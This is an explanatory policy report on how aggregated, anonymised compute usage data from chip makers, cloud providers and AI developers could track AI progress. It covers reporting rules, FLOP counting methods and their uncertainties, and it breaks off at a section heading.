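# Monitoring AI progress through aggregated compute usage data

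## What is compute usage data, and why add it up?

AI systems run on specialised chips, and the companies that own those chips or rent them out record how long the chips run and for which customer. These records are called compute usage data. "Compute" means the calculations that AI chips do, or the capacity to do them. The most capable AI systems need a great deal of compute, so researchers have asked what governments and the public could learn if someone regularly published anonymous totals for many users. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of the firms that rent out AI chips, argued that "aggregated and anonymized compute usage data" would help governments follow the development of AI across different sectors without intruding on any one company. It also suggested using the data to inform policies on unequal access to chips and on markets that a few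 firms dominate.

### Chips, operations and chip-hours

An AI chip does simple arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding, on a great many numbers at once. An AI model is a large collection of numbers, and building and running it consist mainly of this arithmetic. The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Nvidia sells most of them. Google has its own AI chip, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium.

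A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A count of FLOP measures work done, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s when it works with short, 8-bit numbers. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, uses that speed to convert mixed collections of chips into "H100 equivalents", the number of H100s with the same combined rated speed. A count of chips can mislead without such a conversion. In a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Venkat Somala and Josh You report that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were faster.

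Cloud customers usually pay by the chip-hour, which is one AI chip reserved or running for one hour. Egan and Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), point out that anyone who knows the chip-hours can convert them into operations. Suppose a customer reserves 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. At the rated speed, that would come to about 5 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). But chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so real jobs achieve only a share of the rated speed, known as utilisation. An invoice with exact chip-hours therefore gives only a rough estimate of operations. At 34% utilisation, which Heim and colleagues assume in one of their calculations, the same reservation yields about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

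### Training, research and inference

Compute has three main uses, which voice dictation on a phone can illustrate. The first is training, in which a company produces a model that turns speech into text by running a vast number of recordings through chips and adjusting the model's numbers as it goes. Before committing to a long training run, the company's engineers try out smaller versions, perhaps to learn whether recordings from noisy streets improve the result. Research compute is the compute used for such experiments, for producing training data, and for other development work. The third use is inference, which is running the finished model each time somebody dictates a message.

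A single training run takes far more compute than a single inference, but there are so many users that inference can still take more compute in total. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI compute went to inference, and cited an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, divide their compute differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported spending $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 when it filed to go public. Less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and a larger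 share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Research and development compute also covers much more than training the models that customers end up using. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research and synthetic data (training material that AI models generate). Company accounts can obscure this split. Press reports that Epoch AI collected put OpenAI's 2024 spending on "training compute" at $3 billion, six times the estimate for the final runs, so that category must have included much of what others would call research.

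### Who holds the records

When a job runs on an AI chip, several firms each record different information about it. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and part of a second site, for $1.25 billion a month. Suppose a lawyer asks Claude to summarise a contract and the request runs on one of those GPUs.

When Nvidia sells a chip, it records the model, price, buyer and date. Outsiders can estimate sales from public information. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage to estimate that chip makers had delivered more than 15 million H100 equivalents worldwide. Sales figures do not show how chips are used after delivery.

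SpaceX owns the data centre, so it knows when the chip began to run and how much electricity the building draws. It is also the compute provider, the firm that rents out the chips, so it holds the contract and the invoices. One company often has both roles. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and all of them except Meta are major cloud businesses.

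Compute providers have the most complete technical records. Heim and colleagues interviewed several providers, read the privacy policies of others, and found that providers already keep billing logs of which hardware each customer requested and for how many hours. Customers can hardly falsify these entries. To keep the machines working properly, providers also monitor power consumption and the traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip is. By design, they do not normally look at a customer's code or data.

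Anthropic, the developer, knows that the chip was serving a paying customer and not running an experiment, which SpaceX's invoice doesn't show. The lawyer at the end of the chain sees at most a charge for tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure their models' output.

The firm best placed to count chip-hours often doesn't know what they were used for. Getting both facts means combining records from different firms, which can easily count the same chip-hour twice, for example once from SpaceX's invoices and once from Anthropic's logs. Chip-hours can also go uncounted when a company runs its own models on its own chips, since there may be no rental contract. Heim and colleagues propose closing that gap by treating a company's internal supply of compute the same way as a rental.

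### Capacity, usage and the training compute of one model

Discussions of compute often conflate three quantities. Capacity is the number of chips installed, or their combined speed. Usage is the work those chips do over a period. Training compute is the number of operations used to produce a specific model, although sources differ on which stages they include.

Capacity is the easiest to estimate from outside, though estimates have to allow for the delay between a chip's sale and its use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of these were in operation, assuming a chip takes one quarter to get from sale to service. The delay varies, and in early 2025 overheating racks reportedly held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months after delivery.

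Much of the data described as usage data measures capacity. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI "used" about 1.74 million H100 equivalents and Anthropic about 1.19 million. According to its documentation, "used" means available to the developer. Some of the chips may have been idle, and Epoch AI does not model how heavily they were used. Official statistics are even less detailed. The OECD's *AI Compute* indicators list the places where cloud companies offer a given GPU model, but not how many GPUs are there, because the companies do not publish the number.

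In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a true usage record, a database that each AI company would keep of all its jobs. Each row would list the type of work, the kind of chip, the hours and other details such as the model involved. The first row in their mock-up is a research and development job of 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200 chips. The company would weight the hours by how powerful the chip is, add up the rows and publish the total.

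Training one model can take a small share of its developer's total compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If Anthropic's 1.19 million H100 equivalents all worked on one job at 34% utilisation, they would perform 10²⁶ operations on 8-bit numbers in about 35 hours. With 16-bit numbers, which take the H100 about twice as long, they would need about three days. No company runs its whole fleet on one job, but the comparison suggests that a single training run might barely stand out in a quarterly total.

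The two quantities can even move in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025. In August of that year, the company released GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that this release broke with the pattern of using about a hundred times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT.

### What "aggregated" and "anonymised" mean

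Aggregating usage data means adding up the records of many jobs or users and publishing only the sum. Anonymising it means removing whatever identifies a user. A publisher can do either without the other. A list of every customer's chip-hours with the names removed is anonymised but not aggregated, and a reader who knows the industry might still recognise the largest entries. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. The snapshot is aggregated because it adds up many jobs, but it is not anonymised because readers know the jobs are Anthropic's.

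An aggregated report, as Heim and colleagues use the term, might give the total chip-hours that all customers of the large cloud companies used in a quarter, without naming any customer. It might also give separate totals for sectors such as health care and finance.

This is quite different from a duty to report one large training run. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of safety tests. This kind of rule uses a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend such thresholds as a trigger for further scrutiny, such as testing what the model can do. To carry out that scrutiny, the regulator needs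 to know which company is training which model.

An aggregated compute report would resemble a central bank's figure for cash in circulation, which helps people follow the economy but can't help catch a money launderer because it doesn't identify anyone or trigger any action. By contrast, a US business that receives more than $10,000 in cash in one transaction must file a form about that payment, but such a form is useless for following the economy. The aggregated compute report would include the many jobs that fall below any threshold, but it would be a poor way to spot one dangerous model.

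### From records to a trend

Compute is easier to measure than the other ingredients of AI. Data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost, and nobody has a good unit for researchers' talent. AI chips are physical objects that fill large buildings, draw a great deal of power and come from a handful of manufacturers. A chip running one customer's job cannot run another's at the same time. Sastry and colleagues call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", where "excludable" means that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. They also compare the need for foresight about AI with climate policy, where an international panel develops scenarios that governments can use for planning.

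Getting from chip records to a statement about AI progress takes three steps:

1. The records of chip owners, providers and developers add up to a true total, without large gaps or double entries.
2. That total tracks capability, meaning what AI models can do, as measured by tests or by the work they complete.
3. A change in the total therefore says something about the trend, for instance that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

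The reasoning has some merit, because developers would hardly spend billions of dollars on chips without getting better models or more customers. But a compute total does not distinguish between the two. Capability also has no agreed unit of measurement. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but objected that pretraining loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems.

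Each of the three steps is disputed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that there is no common standard for counting compute. Sastry and colleagues themselves call training compute "only a high-level proxy" for what a model can do. Better methods also keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, so rapid progress could go unnoticed if the total stayed flat.

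## Who could report compute use, and what is reported today?

Publishing a true total of compute use would require data from chip makers, data centre owners, compute providers and AI developers, each of which holds part of it. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several ways to get these companies to report. Governments have also written reporting requirements for large models, large clusters of chips and data centre energy use. None of these requirements produces a total of the compute that AI users consume.

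### What each company can and cannot see

| Possible reporter | What it can count | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Chips sold, by model, buyer and date | Resale, and whether the chips are running |
| Data centre owner | Electricity use | What the chips do, and sometimes which chips its tenants have installed |
| Compute provider | Chip-hours for each customer, by type of chip | The purpose of a job, a reseller's customers, and what its customers rent elsewhere |
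| Developer | Its own jobs and their purpose | Other companies' use |

Chip makers would be the simplest to deal with because there are so few of them. But Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, point out that control over a physical chip covers only the initial sale, not later transfers. Sastry and colleagues consider an international chip registry to track those transfers. Makers, sellers and resellers would record every transfer of an AI chip, and auditors would look for missing chips. Each chip would need a physical identifier, and nobody has settled how to add one at low cost without damaging the chip. Even a perfect registry would show only who holds the chips, not whether they are in use.

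A data centre owner can read the electricity meter but may know little else, since many owners rent floor space and power to tenants who bring their own machines. Most large data centres also do work other than AI. Heim and Egan cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 sites worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, and add that only a minority of them hosted AI chips in 2023, though the exact number was unknown.

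A compute provider's billing logs are a better guide to use, partly because customers rarely share an AI chip, so a chip-hour on an invoice normally belongs to one customer. Providers also deal directly with their biggest customers. In 2023, according to Heim and Egan, anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate for them. Providers can ask customers what the chips are for, but the answer is hard to check, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see what customers are running. When another company resells their capacity, providers may not know who the final customer is. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, objected to one US proposal partly because the proposal's definition of a provider ignored what providers can in practice find out about customers.

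Developers could report what their compute is used for, and some publish figures voluntarily. However, Heim and colleagues warn that AI companies' self-reports may be unreliable because the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. For instance, a developer could report computing hours spent on research as customer use to make rivals think its next model was far off.

The obvious arrangement is for providers to report chip-hours and for developers to report how they used them. The two sets of figures could then be checked against each other. If Anthropic reported far fewer hours than SpaceX, Amazon and Google had billed it for, the discrepancy would need to be explained.

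### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim proposed requiring firms that rent out AI chips to check who their customers are, much as banks must. Microsoft had already put forward the idea. A provider would verify the identity of customers whose use passed a compute threshold, keep records on them, and report those who matched a profile that the government considered high-risk. Egan and Heim argued that the scheme, which would not cover inference, could warn officials of sudden advances in AI.

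The US government quickly took up part of the idea. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs by foreigners. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposal in January 2024. The proposal also drew on an earlier order, Executive Order 13984, which called for identity checks on foreign users of American cloud services. The i2Coalition replied that the proposal's scope was incoherent and that it gave providers too little guidance on what an adequate identity check would involve. In March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) as proposed.

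Customer checks remain in export law. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, allows certain chip exports to China on several conditions, including that the buyer screen remote users with "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures. The screening is meant to keep particular people from using the chips, which doesn't require tracking how much everyone else uses.

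*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024), which called for aggregated and anonymised usage data, also proposed a wider role for compute providers as record keepers. In many cases, a provider would not routinely report its records but would hand them over when an existing law required it, for example in response to a warrant. Regulators might receive high-level utilisation figures on request, while the details stayed with the provider. Much of the proposal concerns identifying customers and working out who was responsible after an accident or a crime. The study treats aggregated statistics as a further benefit of records that providers would keep anyway, and it does not specify how often reports should appear or which categories they should use. Neither the US nor the EU has written the proposal for aggregated statistics into law.

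Sastry and colleagues discussed, but did not prescribe, a rule requiring providers to report large compute use to a regulator. Such reports would help because knowing who owns a data centre doesn't reveal who rents it. The researchers also argued that rival countries might want such figures because large, opaque AI investments could create pressure to race, as mistaken estimates of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union pushed the United States to build more missiles during the Cold War. They acknowledged that openness could also speed up a race in some cases, since a country that learned it was only slightly behind might try harder.

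The proposal closest to an aggregated report takes up about a page of a comment that Heim and Egan sent to the Commerce Department in December 2023 on their own behalf. They recommended that the department collect, every six months, the amount of compute that American cloud companies had contracted to each region of the world. These totals were meant to help detect activity that a reporting threshold misses. A developer might split one large job among several providers so that no piece was big enough to report, which is known in banking as structuring. Or Chinese companies might move many small jobs to American clouds to free their own chips for training. Both might raise a regional total, even though reports on individual large runs would not reveal them.

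Heim and Egan meant these totals for the government, with commercially sensitive figures kept confidential, and they didn't ask for a breakdown by purpose or sector. Still, their reasoning also applies to a public report, because thousands of individually unimportant computing jobs can amount to a trend. The department's next proposal took a different approach.

### What the law requires now

The US government briefly collected information from developers. On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning powerful general-purpose models (Federal Register, 2024). In September it proposed making the survey regular.

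The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies to report on four dates a year, starting with 15 April. Each report would have covered any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations that the company was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The company would also have had to disclose any plan to acquire a cluster with a rated speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. The department would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. A company with nothing further to disclose would have had to confirm this each quarter for seven more quarters.

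The proposed timetable would have suited an aggregated report, but the listed topics did not include the number of chip-hours a company had used. The questions were to cover training activities, who held the finished models, how well the company protected them, and the results of safety tests. A cluster's rated speed measures only its capacity. The department never adopted the proposal, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

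The EU's AI Act now requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or after the developer learns that it will. The Act then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer takes on further obligations, such as testing the model for dangerous behaviour. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU threshold with the revoked US order and a non-statutory British code, and found that none of them attached any obligation to inference. Even if the Commission added up all the EU notifications, the total would therefore omit the compute used to serve customers.

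Notifications of training runs would also omit most research. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of released models used about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The sum of notified runs might therefore show fairly well how large individual models have become, but it would be a poor measure of the total compute used to develop them.

Two American states regulate developers more directly. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish an anonymised and aggregated summary every year from 2027. So California has already legislated for aggregated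 reporting of data from AI developers, but on incidents, not compute. New York's similar RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The newest US rule concerns rented compute. In 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, said its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. Chinese companies could therefore use chips abroad that they were not allowed to import, as the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. BIS (2026) issued the new rule in November to stop companies from getting around its chip restrictions this way.

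Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an export-control measure that multiplies a chip's rated speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, and sites already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

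An operator has to add up the compute it provides to all customers from the countries concerned to know whether it is above the limit. The rule therefore pushes companies to keep a tally much like the one Heim and Egan wanted the government to collect. But each tally covers one group of customers and counts the rated speed of the chips instead of the hours they run, and no office combines the tallies. The rule also requires some reports from exporters who ship chips to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Those reports concern deliveries, so they could improve estimates of capacity but not of use.

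Each of these duties applies to a particular model, developer, customer or shipment. A regulator who wants to inspect a model or refuse a licence needs to know only about exceptional cases, but a total must also include the ordinary ones.

### The EU's data centre database

The nearest working precedent is the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report on their energy performance. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so a site with roughly 400 of these chips, or other equipment that needs as much power, would meet the threshold. Heim and colleagues give the first deadline as 15 May 2024, but the Commission later moved it to September. Reports have since been due every May.

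Each site reports its energy and water use, floor area, installed power and data traffic, among other things. The figures go into a European database. The Commission publishes totals and averages for each country and for the EU, but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Competing companies therefore already send sensitive operating data to a public authority. Whether a site must report depends on its size, not on any suspicion about what happens there.

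The database has shortcomings as a measure of AI. It counts a kilowatt-hour that runs a bank's payment records the same as one that trains a model. Newer chips do more operations with the same electricity, so energy use can stay flat while compute grows. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt, and coverage was patchy at first. Reporting is also annual, and because one company's capacity can quadruple in a year, the figures could be badly out of date by the following summer.

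Most of these problems come from the questions on the form. Adding a line for the number of AI chips on site and the hours they ran would probably be easier than building a new scheme. The added line would still not show what the chips were doing, which the site's operator is often unable to report.

### What a quarterly report might look like

The table below uses invented figures to show what a national report could look like if compute providers supplied chip-hours and customers declared their sector and purpose. Chip-hours are in millions of H100-equivalent hours. A large user consumed more than 70 million chip-hours in the quarter, about the amount needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations under Heim and Egan's 2023 assumptions of a $350 million cost at $5 per chip-hour.

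| Chip-hours (millions) | Purpose | Sector of user | Size of user |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | Training and research | AI developers | Large |
| 240 | Training and research | AI developers | Small and medium |
| 90 | Training and research | Universities and public research | Small and medium |
| 1,650 | Serving customers | AI developers | Large |
| 130 | Running models | Finance | Small and medium |
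| 60 | Running models | Health care | Small and medium |
| 730 | Not stated | Other or unknown | All sizes |
| **5,000** | **All purposes** | **All sectors** | **All sizes** |

The total is equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s running continuously for three months. Suppose that in the next quarter the first row rose to 2,800 and the others hardly moved. Readers would learn that large developers had used a third more compute to build models, and that the growth was unrelated to customer demand. No report that the law now requires would reveal this. The figures would not show whether the increase came from one company or several, or whether the models had improved.

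Some of the cells would be harder to fill than they look. Chip-hours come straight from the billing logs, but a user's size is harder to establish, because a company that rents from four providers would look like four smaller companies until someone matched the records. A user's sector is even less certain. When a lawyer asks Claude to summarise a contract, the chip-hours are recorded under Anthropic's account and counted under AI developers rather than legal services. The table includes 730 million chip-hours with no stated purpose because a real report would almost certainly have such a row, and a large one might matter more than any of the rows above it. The row for large developers might contain so few companies that insiders could work out whose figures they were, a problem that statistical offices have rules for.

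### Cost, legal authority and a central store of secrets

Cloud companies have some reason to worry about the cost of reporting. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that know-your-customer compliance in finance cost $56.7 billion across the United States and Canada in 2022. They answer that banks have to check every customer, whereas a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would affect very few users of AI chips. That argument holds for identity checks but not for an aggregated report, which is useful because it includes smaller users. They argue more convincingly that six-monthly totals by region would add little work, since providers already have the figures. The same is true of chip-hours in general. Most of the expense would probably come from collecting data on purpose and sector, which don't appear on an invoice. A first version could omit those two items and exempt the smallest providers.

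Heim and Egan also worry that customers would move to countries with lighter rules if the United States acted alone. That risk seems smaller for statistics than for licences or identity checks. A company that might lose access to its chips has a strong motive to leave, but contributing anonymously to a national total is a small burden.

Legal authority is a more serious obstacle in the United States. The January 2024 proposal on cloud customers relied partly on emergency economic powers and covered only foreign customers, so it offers no basis for counting what Americans use. The September 2024 proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. That power predates Executive Order 14110 and survived its revocation, although Congress has to renew the Act periodically. Using it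 to produce a public statistic would stretch that purpose, however. In the September proposal, the department also promised to keep everything companies submitted confidential, and it would need to show that publishing totals was compatible with that promise. A short statute that authorised the collection and named the office responsible would be safer than relying on either power.

Europe has fewer difficulties of this kind. Its data centre database already has a legal basis, and Heim and colleagues note that European privacy law protects individuals much more strictly than companies.

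Putting all the data in one place would be risky. Sastry and colleagues write that a regulator who combined reports on large compute use would have great insight into the state of frontier AI, and that the information would be "a uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage". An official who left the regulator for one of the companies could also take valuable knowledge along, even without copying any files. If the reports contained hints about how to build better models, a leak could help less careful developers catch up.

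The simplest protection is to collect less. An office that wants quarterly totals does not need model names, safety test results or cluster locations, all of which were to be reported under the US proposals or the executive order behind them. Each provider could add up its own customers' compute use and submit only the totals. Heim and Egan suggest information should flow only from companies to the government, which would also ease the antitrust concern that competitors might learn about each other's business.

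An office that receives only sums can't tell whether two providers have counted the same chips, or whether four medium-sized users are really one large one. To correct such errors, it needs some detail about individual customers, which is also what a spy would want. One possible solution is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. Heim and Egan proposed it for catching customers who split up their jobs to stay under a threshold, and it could work equally well for putting users in the right size band. It would not prevent double counting between a provider's invoices and a developer's own logs, which would require a common rule about who reports which hours.

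## How is compute counted, and what goes uncounted?

An office could add up reports from different companies only if they all counted compute the same way. CSET noted that there is no common standard and compared compute with money. A company can combine its accounts at several banks in one set of books because accountants follow shared rules, but even the divisions of one large company may keep compute records that don't match.

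Researchers can count the operations in a training run in two ways, from the design of the model or from the chips that trained it.

### Counting from the model

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens. The numbers that training adjusts are the model's parameters. In a "dense" transformer, every parameter takes part in processing every token. The chip multiplies the parameter by another number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. This first step, the forward pass, produces a prediction of the next token. The backward pass then works out how to change each parameter so that the prediction improves, and it takes about four more operations per parameter. With six operations for each parameter and each token, the total is:

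**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The European Commission (2025) uses this formula in its guidelines on the AI Act and works through several examples. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Training a model with 600 million parameters took more, 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its training text was eleven times as long.

The formula needs adjusting for some designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only some of the parameters and only those count. The formula also omits the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. This omission is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, checked it. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters,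 the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

A developer can do this sum before training begins, but outsiders usually can't because many developers keep the number of parameters and tokens secret. A compute provider therefore has to calculate compute from the chips used.

### Counting from the chips

The second method needs four figures:

**training compute = number of chips × rated speed × time × utilisation**

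Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is 21.6 million chip-hours, or about 7.8 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. The amount of compute this represents depends on how many bits the chips use to store each number. Shorter numbers are less exact, but an H100 can process twice as many of them per second.

| Number format | Rated speed of one H100 (FLOP/s) | Training compute at 40% utilisation (FLOP) |
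|---|---:|---:|
| 8-bit | 1.979 × 10¹⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-bit | 0.989 × 10¹⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

Both rows have the same chip-hours and probably the same bill. An invoice doesn't give the number format, so a provider who guessed it wrong would misestimate the compute by a factor of two. The developer could use the first formula to determine which row is right. If the model had 300 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, the result would be about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the 16-bit row.

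In *Please Report Your Compute*, Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu (2023) ask researchers to publish a count of FLOP along with the number format, and reject chip type and training time as a substitute. They found that none of the prize-winning papers at three major AI conferences in 2021 stated their compute unambiguously. FLOP counts can also be confusing because some researchers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total.

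The Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. So does the *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute published in 2024 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. One reason, according to Erben and colleagues, is that longer numbers make a model only slightly better for the same number of operations. The rule makes sense for judging one model, but it also means that a developer can double its reported compute by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training on the same chips.

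Utilisation is even less certain. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for training language models at 20% to 60%. If a provider knew only that a customer had used 10,000 H100s for 90 days, its estimate of the compute used could plausibly range from 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (16-bit numbers at 20% utilisation) to 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (8-bit numbers at 60%), a sixfold difference.

Monitoring software often uses "utilisation" in a second sense, to mean the share of time in which a chip is doing anything at all. A chip can be busy all day by that measure and still run at only 40% of its rated speed. Putting 100% into the formula instead of 40% would overstate the compute by a factor of two and a half.

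When developers have published enough to use both methods, the results are fairly close. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both estimates and that regulators take the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is within about 18% of each. The Commission lets developers choose either method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Since the typical gap between the methods is larger than 30%, a developer near a threshold might be tempted to choose the one that gives the lower number.

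### Theoretical and measured compute

Heim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of estimate that a compute provider can make. One is theoretical compute, which the provider calculates from billing records and an assumed utilisation, as in the example of the 10,000 H100s. If the provider leaves out utilisation, the result is an upper bound, because a chip cannot run faster than its rated speed.

The second kind, which Heim and colleagues call "empirical", comes from readings of the machines while they run. Counters on a chip record how many instructions it has run, although a provider may need the chip maker's software to read them. A provider can also measure the flow of data between a chip and its memory, and use the power and network readings it already takes. Power is the easiest to read from outside, but it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so the provider has to calibrate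 the reading for each type of chip. Measured compute is still only an upper limit on what any one job used, because some of the operations may belong to other work.

In 2026, a researcher tested how well such readings work without access to the customer's code. The researcher ran small training jobs on two Nvidia V100s, which are several generations old, in 88 configurations that varied the size of the model, the length of the texts and other settings. During each job, the researcher recorded power, memory activity and the traffic between the two chips, and used software to count the operations directly as the correct answer. The researcher then fitted several estimators to two-thirds of the configurations and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits.

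The best estimator, a small neural network, had a median error of 10.4% on the held-out jobs. A simple formula that used only power did nearly as well, at 12.9%, and adding memory and network readings to it raised the error to 15.1%. When the researcher designed jobs to mislead the estimators, the median error rose to about 25%.

These were easy conditions. Every configuration kept both chips busy at least 80% of the time and used 16-bit numbers, whereas a frontier developer may run tens of thousands of newer chips in a mixture of number formats. Even so, an error of 25% is much smaller than the sixfold range of estimates consistent with billing records.

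A sensible compromise for an aggregated report would be to collect chip-hours from every provider but measure utilisation on only a sample of jobs, as statistical offices survey a sample of households. According to Heim and colleagues, providers would have to state in their terms of service how they collect, store and use such readings.

### Converting chips to H100 equivalents

A national total would include many kinds of chips. Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents using their rated 8-bit speeds, so an Nvidia GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and an Amazon Trainium2 as about 0.66. A data centre with 1,000 GB200s, 1,000 Trainium2s and 1,000 H100s would have about 4,200 H100 equivalents.

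The conversion is simple, and anyone can check it against the makers' data sheets. But the ratio between two chips depends on the number format. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) lists rated speeds for AMD's MI210 and Nvidia's A100. At 16 bits, the MI210 has 58% of the A100's rated speed. For nominally 32-bit work, in which both chips shorten the numbers internally to save time, the MI210's rated speed is 16% higher. So the format chosen for the conversion could make a cluster of MI210s count as more or less compute than the same number of A100s, regardless of how its owner uses it.

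Rated speed also leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, and Epoch AI counts it as one H100 equivalent, but its memory is larger and faster. This matters a great deal for inference, because a chip generating an answer one token at a time often spends longer fetching parameters from memory than calculating with them. A company that replaced its H100s with H200s could therefore serve more customers with the same number of H100 equivalents. Rated speed also omits the quality of a chip's software and its connections to other chips, which both affect how much work gets done.

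A good report would publish chip-hours for each major type of chip next to the total in H100-equivalents. Readers could then apply a different conversion if the H100 became a poor basis for comparison, which will probably happen as chips with new number formats replace it.

### Which jobs belong to a model?

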